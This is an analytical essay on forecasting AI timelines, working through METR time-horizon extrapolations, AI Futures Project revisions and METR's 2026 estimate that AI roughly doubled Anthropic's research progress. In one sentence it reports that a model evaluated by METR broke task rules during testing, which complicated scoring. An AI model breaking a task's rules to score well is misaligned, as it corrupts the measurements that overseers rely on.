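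The best evidence for the other side is the nearly fivefold growth in AI companies' revenue in 2025, since customers presumably pay because the models help them. But sales figures don't show which work the models help with. If most of the money came from programming, revenue could grow quickly without AI getting much better at work that is hard to check.

Knowing whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing would help. Greenblatt estimated in early 2026 that time horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies were two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks, and that the gap wasn't widening quickly. A constant factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, performance on real work trails the benchmark by less than a year. Naam's ratio of 41, which is less certain, would mean a delay of a little over three years. Either delay is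 short compared with the decades between Lifland's and Erdil's forecasts. Despite benchmark gains, AGI would remain as far away as Erdil expects only if the gap kept widening or if AGI depended on abilities that neither kind of task measures.

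## Converting faster progress into an earlier date

Once a forecaster decides that a result reflects real progress towards a milestone, they can convert it into a date by extending a trend. Most people use METR's time horizons because the horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

### The doubling formula

If the time horizon is h today and doubles every D months, it will be h × 2^(t/D) after t months. Setting that equal to a target H and solving for t gives

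time to target = D × log2(H / h)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still to come, and D is how long each one takes.

In May 2026, the longest 80% time horizon METR had reported was 3.1 hours. Suppose a milestone needs an 80% horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. That is 54 times the present level, or 5.75 doublings away. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, reaching the milestone takes 40 months, until September 2029. At four months per doubling, it takes 23 months, until April 2028.

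A forecaster can bring the date forward by raising the present level, shortening the doubling time or lowering the target.

| Present level and target | Doublings left | Months at 7 per doubling | Months at 4 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, working month | 5.75 | 40 | 23 |
| 6.2 hours, working month | 4.75 | 33 | 19 |
| 3.1 hours, working week | 3.7 | 26 | 15 |
| 3.1 hours, working year | 9.3 | 65 | 37 |

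If a model is twice as good as expected, the forecast date becomes one doubling time earlier, however far away the target is. Halving the target has the same effect. A faster trend saves time on every remaining doubling, so shortening the doubling time from seven months to four makes the forecast date 17 months earlier for the working-month target and 28 months earlier for the working-year target. If the doubling time stayed at seven months, a model would have to be 5.5 times as good as expected to save 17 months.

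After an unexpectedly good model, the forecaster has to decide whether it was a single step up or the start of a steeper trend, and can easily count it as both. Suppose the horizon seems to have risen eightfold in a year to 3.1 hours, which is three doublings of four months each. If the latest measurement was twice too high, a typical error for METR, the true horizon is 1.55 hours and there were only two doublings of six months each. The working-month target is then 40 months away instead of 23. Fitting the trend to many models makes it less sensitive to the last one, but the errors in the current horizon and the growth rate still push the date in the same direction.

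In January 2026, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly more than the old trend implied. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, raised the year-end forecast to more than 100 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late November, recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. That is 0.7 doublings above Cotra's January forecast and at least 1.3 below her March one. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime and the year wasn't over, but she may well have overcorrected.

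### Choosing a doubling time

The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR's update to its tasks and estimates, gives three doubling times for the 50% horizon. METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for 5.75 doublings | Arrival, counting from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 37 months | June 2029 |
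| 2023 onwards | 131 days | 25 months | May 2028 |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days | 17 months | September 2027 |

Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the date forward by 20 months. The recent models are more relevant if something changed in 2024, but there are fewer of them, so noise affects the trend more.

Some of the apparent acceleration came from METR's new task set. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. After METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, it fell to 131 days. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. Over 5.75 doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast date forward by more than six months, even with no new models. METR thinks the new set is better, so forecasters were right to switch, but they should have restated their old forecasts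 on the new measure before deciding how surprised to be by the next model.

The fast trend may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. Companies can multiply a small reinforcement learning budget quickly, but once it is a large share of total compute spending, it can't grow much faster than the total. The slowdown hadn't appeared by November, when Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year. At that rate, the working-month target would be reached in January 2028, under 21 months from May 2026.

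November's working week is the wrong present level to use in the formula here, because METR's headline figures are for 50% success and this target is for 80%. Using 40 hours instead of 3.1 would remove 3.7 doublings from the forecast, more than a year of progress.

### The April 2026 revision

The AI Futures Project changed all three inputs in the spring of 2026, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The project switched to METR's new estimates and added three recently evaluated models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of work to one, which removes 1.58 doublings. His median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028.

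The formula gives a rough idea of which change mattered most. The inputs are a present 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the figure the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panelists that spring, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings left | Months per doubling | Months to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old target, old doubling time | 12.0 | 5.5 | 66 |
| New target only | 10.4 | 5.5 | 57 |
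| New doubling time only | 12.0 | 4 | 48 |
| Both new | 10.4 | 4 | 42 |

The shorter doubling time alone brings the date forward by 18 months, and the lower target alone by nine. Together they bring it forward by 24 months rather than 27, because the doublings he removed by lowering the target would have taken only four months each at the faster pace.

His published median moved by about a year and a half, and both the old and new dates were more than a year earlier than this table implies. In the group's full model, the horizon can grow faster than exponentially, so later doublings take less time and each matters less. The ranking of the two changes is therefore more reliable than the number of months.

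Lifland's median moved by about as much, from early 2032 to mid 2030, although he changed his doubling time less and the group reported no change to his target. Cutting a month from each of 12 doublings would bring the date forward by only a year. His forecast was later and more spread out, so the same evidence could move its median further.

Opus 4.6 was one of the newly evaluated models in this revision, so it affected the present level and the trend. Kokotajlo also gave its "impressiveness" as his reason for lowering the target. Lowering the target is legitimate if he had separate evidence, such as seeing the model do more useful work than he would have expected at its measured horizon. If he was impressed mainly by the horizon, he counted the same result again.

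Kokotajlo and colleagues also had evidence from outside METR's chart. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. They also estimated in February that events were moving at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, an event the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take 24 / 0.65, or 37 months, and the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028. After more data came in, the AI Futures Project raised the figure to about 75%, which would cut the 37 months to 32.

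### From point estimates to a distribution

A single date from the formula doesn't show how uncertain the inputs are. The simplest way to show that uncertainty is to give each input a low, middle and high value and calculate the date for every combination.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present 80% horizon | 1.55 hours | 3.1 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Doubling time | 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
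| Target | 40 hours | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |

If the 27 combinations are equally likely, the median is 26 months, the 10th percentile is 11 and the 90th is 58. A forecaster who used only the three middle values would get 23 months, slightly earlier than the median, and would not see that five years was a realistic possibility.

Suppose METR then published a measurement that fixed the present horizon at exactly 3.1 hours. The full range would narrow only from 8–72 months to 11–65 months. Learning instead that the target was 167 hours would narrow it to 14–47 months. Forecasters can't learn the target from a new point on METR's chart, yet many spend more time on the chart than on the target.

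In practice a forecaster would draw thousands of random values from smooth distributions and let some inputs vary together. If noise has made the latest horizon estimate too high, the estimated doubling time is probably too short as well. Treating those errors as independent makes the range of dates too narrow.

### Why nobody agrees on the target

Kokotajlo made a large change when he lowered his target time horizon from three years to one, but forecasters could defend targets much further apart than that. Lifland and colleagues concluded in August that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

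Cotra argues that a fairly short horizon might be enough because long projects can be divided into shorter tasks. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failed test, since each step depends on the last. A month-long project is easier to split, and companies nearly always break a project that takes years into smaller ones. She thinks very few tasks inherently take a year, though a mathematician's struggle with one hard conjecture might. If that's right, AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage a project of any size, with some assigning work and others doing it. Starting from 3.1 hours, it takes 4.7 doublings to reach 80 hours, compared with 10.9 to reach three years of work. At four months per doubling, AI would reach the 80-hour target about two years earlier.

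She thinks this probably won't fully work. People on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written instructions don't capture, and it might take two months to divide a six-month project into pieces that don't require that understanding. But AI agents are cheap to run and can do tedious work, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do, and the approach could work for a surprising range of software.

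The target could also be longer than a forecaster expects, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. The people who set the human times had little background on each task, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. Someone who knows the project well might do it much faster. An AI company deciding whether AI could replace its programmers would compare it with people who already know the company's code.

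### Growth that speeds up or slows down

The formula assumes that every doubling takes the same time. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the working-month target would be 18 months away instead of 23. If each took 10% longer, it would be 29 months away. For a target of three years of work, the range is much wider, from 27 to 73 months.

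If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the total (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on) never exceeds 40 months. The horizon would therefore pass any target, however long, within 40 months. This is why forecasters who disagree about the shape of the curve can reach very different dates from the same data.

Cotra's argument about dividing up projects gives a reason to expect something like this, since an AI able to complete projects of any length would have an infinite horizon. Automated research could also speed up growth. But METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR hasn't seen growth slow down either. The AI Futures Project expects slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, which would lengthen the doubling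 time unless AI offset the slowdown.

One doubling of the time horizon also need not represent the same gain in ability as the next. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Whether progress looks exponential therefore depends on which measure is plotted. A forecaster can still use a trend that has held for years, but should be less sure of it at untested horizons.

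### Running out of long tasks

METR's tasks have become too easy to measure the best models well. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that would take people more than eight hours. The 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, uncertainty about the present level alone spans more than 14 months of progress. In May, METR began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

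The human completion times are least reliable for the same long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of tasks in the whole set lacked a valid measured time. The resulting errors may matter less than they seem to, because even the 2.3-fold error that ErnestScribbler considered would move a date by less than five months with a doubling time of four months. But the stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, which could have distorted the doubling time itself, and ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

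Scoring decisions also matter more than they used to. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model broke a task's rules. Newsroom America reports that in November METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. These tasks let METR measure further progress, but the results rely on estimated times and less clear-cut scores.

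### The delay between ability and use

A model can reach the target on a benchmark well before it can do the corresponding job. In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its agents performed on its own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). They did much better at checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). A 46% success rate suggests a 50% time horizon of a little under three hours on this work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks at the time. The gap is around 3.7 doublings, or 13 months at November's doubling rate.

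This calculation treats the delay as a number of doublings, so a faster trend shortens it, but other delays take a fixed amount of time. If a company needs a year to test a system, rewrite its procedures and persuade its staff, the date is a year later whether the horizon doubles every seven months or every four. The gap between benchmarks and real work may also be widening. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, real work has a longer doubling time than the benchmarks, and adding a fixed delay will not correct for the difference.

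Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its general index of capabilities. AI can also help a company's researchers without speeding up overall progress to the same degree. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with those measures, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks.

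### The August 2026 move to speed-up and revenue

Because of the problems with the target and the shape of the curve, the AI Futures Project looked for other trends to extend. In August, Lifland and colleagues added AI companies' revenue and what they call coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at those companies. They prefer to extend coding uplift.

An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus 1. The formula becomes

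time to target = D × log2((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Subtracting 1 from each uplift gives a ratio of 19 to 1. Reaching the target therefore takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The target matters much less here than it did with time horizons. It is 32 in the median case of the group's full model, and using that instead of 20 adds only three and a half months. But the present level is now much harder to estimate.

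| Present uplift | Basis | Doublings to 20 | Months at 5 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's experiment | 8.9 | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.7 | 13 |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, since METR thinks its estimate is too low. The survey figure is probably too high, because programmers badly misjudged their own speed in METR's first trial. The two figures lead to dates two and a half years apart, more than the difference between a one-year and a three-year target on the old method.

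The doubling time also depends on surveys. Anthropic's employees reported that their uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives a twelvefold rise, which implies a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos, which the staff were using by then, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. The result is also sensitive to the first survey. If the initial uplift was really 1.5, a rise to 4 would imply a doubling time of 2.7 months.

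Companies record revenue in dollars, so it doesn't depend on staff guesses. But it also comes from work other than programming, and nobody has observed how much a company earns by the time it could do without its programmers.

The three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which surprised and somewhat encouraged the group. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without seeing the others' results. In August, the group moved its dates only slightly earlier and felt somewhat more confident in them. It revised the dates again in November, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was progressing.

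## What to do when a result falls outside the model's range

Extending a trend gives sensible dates as long as new results land near it. But sometimes something happens that the model gave only a few percent probability. The forecaster can then keep the model and condition on the result, discarding every simulated future that doesn't match it. They can change the model's inputs until the result is no longer surprising. Or they can conclude that the model leaves out something important and replace its structure. The AI Futures Project faced this choice in November 2026, after METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

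### Keeping, adjusting or replacing a model

A forecasting model of this kind usually runs thousands of times with different random values for its uncertain inputs. If 400 of 10,000 runs produce the surprising result, the forecaster bases the new forecast on only those 400. This applies Bayes' rule inside the model, and it gives the right answer if the model is right.

But the surviving runs may match for the wrong reason. Say a commuter has a model of her train journey, which usually takes 40 minutes. In the model, it takes 75 only if every signal and stop goes badly. One evening she is still on the train after 70 minutes. If she conditions on that, only the unluckiest runs survive, and in those she arrives in about five minutes. A broken-down train ahead would explain the delay much better and could easily keep her there for another hour, but her model doesn't include breakdowns.

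She could have protected herself by giving some probability to a rival model in advance. Suppose a forecaster puts 90% on a main model, which gave the result a 4% chance, and 10% on a rival, which gave it a 40% chance. After the result, the rival's probability is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.04) = 53%

The rival model is now slightly more likely than the main one. If the rival had started at 1%, it would have risen to only 9%, and from 30% it would have risen to 81%. A forecaster who had given the main model a probability of 100% could never abandon it by this calculation, whatever the evidence. A forecaster with no particular rival in mind can still reserve some probability for the main model being wrong, although it's hard to know what such a vague alternative predicts.

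The 53% figure applies if the forecaster saw the result itself, but forecasters usually see only an estimate of it. Suppose the estimate would come out this high 15% of the time even if the true figure were lower. The estimate then has about an 18% chance under the main model and a 49% chance under the rival, so the rival's probability rises from 10% to only 23%. A 4% outcome may also be due to chance. Someone who tracks ten independent quantities has a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one land in a given 4% tail.

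Changing the inputs is the easiest repair to abuse, because a forecaster can make nearly any model fit one new number by adjusting them. The adjusted model should still fit the older data, and ideally separate evidence should support the new input. If no reasonable inputs fit both the old results and the new one, the model's structure is probably wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

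Their main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. They compared the index's growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with its growth since then.

| Estimate | New rate as a multiple of the old one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
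| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend would be the better guide to its progress. The overall judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and models score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks.

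METR guesses that AI is causing most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, so the redactions didn't hide a different verdict. But METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders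 can't choose between them.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August, it told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, although Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These figures all rest on Anthropic's data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

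Anthropic's Mythos models, which first appeared in the spring, scored far above their predecessors, and progress might have jumped once and then continued at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models fit this pattern but argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits quite well. If so, Anthropic has still sped up, but extrapolating at 1.9 times the old rate will give dates that are too early.

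### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's figures, a result to which even their boldest August forecast had assigned a probability below 4%. The number is easy to reproduce. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2 to the power 0.8, or 1.74. However, the result depends heavily on METR's estimates of the overall acceleration and AI's share of it. If AI accounts for only half of the doubling, the factor falls to 1.41. If AI's share is 80% but the overall acceleration is 1.4, as it is across all developers, the factor is 1.31. That is just above the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz.

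In the AI Futures Project's model, progress depends on how many experiments a company can run and on its "research taste", its judgement about which experiments are worth running. AI replaces the researchers it is better than, so its effect on taste starts small and then grows quickly. The group left the model and its input ranges unchanged but kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

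The date is so early because only unusual runs reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026. In the median surviving run, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, and it goes on to automate more of the research, which speeds up progress further. But METR found that AI couldn't yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training, which seems at odds with AI choosing experiments as well as a typical researcher. Both could be true if AI has good judgement but can't complete a project on its own. If its judgement is worse than a typical researcher's, the surviving runs make the commuter's mistake of reaching the right speed-up through the wrong cause.

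The group then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026, and the forecast moved later. This is because a run that has to match only the November figure can do so by rising sharply just beforehand. If AI's effect is measured as the speed-up minus 1, like coding uplift, going from 0.2 in May to 0.7 in November means doubling every 3.3 months. A run that was at only 0.1 in May would have been doubling every 2.1 months, and would probably reach the milestone sooner.

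Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, November condition only | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
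| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

The July and December dates for uplift per index point come from different assumptions about the past. The later date accepts what Anthropic's staff reported about earlier models. The earlier one assumes that AI did no meaningful automation a year ago, so the whole speed-up has happened since. Davidson's date applies only if AI can keep accelerating its own progress without extra compute. Several of the other methods leave out further speed-up from automation, which could make their dates too late. The staff reports could be too optimistic, which would make the date based on them too early.

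Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but they aren't fully independent. Most of the methods use Anthropic's data, METR's estimate or both, so an error in either would shift several dates at once. The filtered model will be tested first. If February ends without anything close to a Superhuman AI Researcher, its median will have been too early, but the dates from the simpler extrapolations won't have passed yet.

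Filtering also doesn't explain why the model gave the result so little probability. Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's inputs and its structure, but they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidate explanations involves coding AI close to the Automated Coder level. The model's history suggests a related explanation. When the group rebuilt the model in December 2025, its forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes this largely to the group becoming less optimistic about speed-ups before full automation. Two months after the rebuild, the group found progress lagging behind *AI 2027*, which seemed to support the change. The rebuild now seems to have removed something the older version had right.

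METR (2026) had noticed the same gap in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. It objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, offers a way to locate the error. More capable AI does more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. He now thinks capability increases labour much more than he had believed, since a moderate rise in the index came with a large rise in useful labour. Someone who doubts that AI is doing so much work still has to change the model to explain why progress got faster. They could say that each unit of effort now produces more progress than before, perhaps because reinforcement learning made improvements easier to find.

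### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working if AI has doubled the company's progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

Suppose more training compute and better methods had each contributed half of the progress. If compute's contribution hasn't changed, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If methods had contributed two-thirds, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and about AI's share of it.

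Researchers find better methods by thinking and by running experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, which gives

rate of improvement in methods = √(research labour × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, doubling the left side takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. She then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, leaving harder ones. She finds this surprisingly close to the 12-fold speed-up from internal models that Anthropic's staff had informally reported.

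A tenfold speed-up in this sense means a researcher gets ten days of working time for every calendar day. That is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, who would have to divide up the work and keep one another informed. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped Anthropic up this much.

Anthropic had used a very different conversion. In the spring, when its staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than it was seeing. Greenblatt rejected this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, arguing that a 40-fold speed-up of researchers would much more than double progress. The 12-fold speed-up Anthropic's staff reported in October is more than enough to explain what METR measured if Cotra's conversion is right, but too small if Anthropic's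 is.

Her headline forecast is that "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year", where superintelligence means AI far better than people at almost everything. This depends on the acceleration compounding, meaning that each better AI has to speed up the research that produces the next one by even more.

The forecast depends heavily on whether the faster pace holds steady or keeps accelerating. If a milestone is four years away at the old pace, it is two years away at a steady pace twice as fast. If progress starts at twice the old pace and the pace doubles every six months, the milestone is eleven and a half months away.

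Cotra's own argument also shows how compounding could fail. Because discoveries get harder, AI has to give researchers a growing uplift just to keep progress at its new rate. If the uplift stopped growing at tenfold, progress would gradually slow again. Compounding therefore requires the uplift to grow faster than the research gets harder, and a year of doubled progress can't show that the uplift will keep doing so.

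### Whether AI caused the speed-up

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli points out, not in compute for experiments. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. The doubling would also halve the labour that Cotra's formula requires, from 4 to 9 times the old level to 2 to 4.5 times.

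Tadepalli thinks a rise of this kind is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experiments to run. AI would then still be part of the cause, since the extra compute would be a response to it. The split between AI's help and extra compute still matters to a forecaster, because AI's help might keep growing as the models improve, while somebody has to pay for every additional experiment.

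Tadepalli also thinks the reported uplifts are far too high. The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji reactions, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. Tadepalli had used a sevenfold speed-up in his first analysis of METR's findings, which largely endorsed them. He later worked out that a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI models. He suspects that few of its researchers would agree.

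OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts those answers into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for each researcher, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. This understates AI's total contribution, because the survey compared the newest AI with an older model rather than with no AI. But GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, soon after METR's earlier period ended, so the comparison covers most of the time in which the acceleration happened. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be only slightly higher than the survey implies.

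Question wording may explain part of the gap between the two companies. Tadepalli bets that people who report being 12 times as productive wouldn't say they were 1,100% more productive. METR had similarly complained that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing.

Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of them, apparently driven by reasoning models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that when Mythos jumped ahead in the spring, Anthropic said the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". METR's 80% figure applies to the acceleration happening now, so it can be right even if people were responsible for the jump. But the human research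 behind the jump presumably also raised the index over the year METR measured, and the public evidence isn't detailed enough to separate the two.

### One company or the whole field

If AI now drives much of the progress in AI, other leading companies should be speeding up too. In October, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal capability index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually good score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment.

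Tadepalli goes further and treats Google DeepMind's recovery as evidence against the importance of AI uplift. Its public models went from well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly level with them in the six months to November. If the best internal models gave their owners a large and growing advantage, a company with weaker ones shouldn't have been able to catch up. He concedes that Google DeepMind's unreleased models may still be behind.

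A week after he wrote this, the company's account changed. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief, said that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in the recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). If so, AI may have caused the catching up, and Tadepalli's argument is much weaker. But the October report contained measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview and gave no figure. Both could be accurate, because Google DeepMind had released stronger models in between. A forecaster who moved a date by years because of METR's report should at least be able to say how far they moved it back because of the October report.

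Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, so outsiders must either trust it or reason from the public figures.

Some economists believe that if researchers speed up but compute doesn't increase, compute will still limit progress. Davidson, reasoning from the public figures, thinks a doubling of progress from extra labour alone rules out the strongest form of that view. Compute could still become a limit later, which he always considered more plausible. Another possible limit is that some methods pay off only at larger scales. He has therefore moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Even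 without one, he expects progress to become two to three times as fast once AI fully automates the research.

Davidson's argument against strong bottlenecks depends on compute growth not having accelerated, which is what METR found for training compute. But if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also let its researchers run many more experiments, they may have sped up partly because the company relaxed the limit that Davidson thinks they overcame.

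## What a run of surprises in one direction implies

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier in April 2026, slightly earlier again in August and much earlier in November. A forecaster with that record might wonder whether to move the next forecast earlier before new evidence arrives. Probability theory limits such adjustments, but less than many forecasters think.

### What the rule forbids

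Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2032. She is waiting to see whether the next AI models can run a research project without help, and thinks there is a 40% chance that they can. If they can, she will raise her probability to 54%. If they can't, she will lower it to 14%. Her average future probability is

0.4 × 54% + 0.6 × 14% = 30%

which is also her present probability. The two have to match. The first product is the chance that the models succeed and AGI arrives by 2032, and the second is the chance that they fail and AGI arrives anyway. AGI can't arrive by 2032 in any other way, so the products must add up to the probability she gives it now.

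A rational forecaster's probability for an event today equals the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later, which mathematicians call the martingale property. Suppose she says 20% today but thinks there is a 40% chance she will move to 54% and a 60% chance she will move to 14%. She then expects to rise by ten points on average, so she should raise her forecast to 30% now.

The rule also limits how likely a steep rise in a forecaster's own probability can be. If there is a chance q that a probability p will grow to k times its present size, the average of its possible future values is at least q × k × p. That average can't exceed p, so q can't exceed 1/k. A forecaster should therefore put the chance that their probability for something will double at 50% or less, and the chance that it will rise tenfold at 10% or less.

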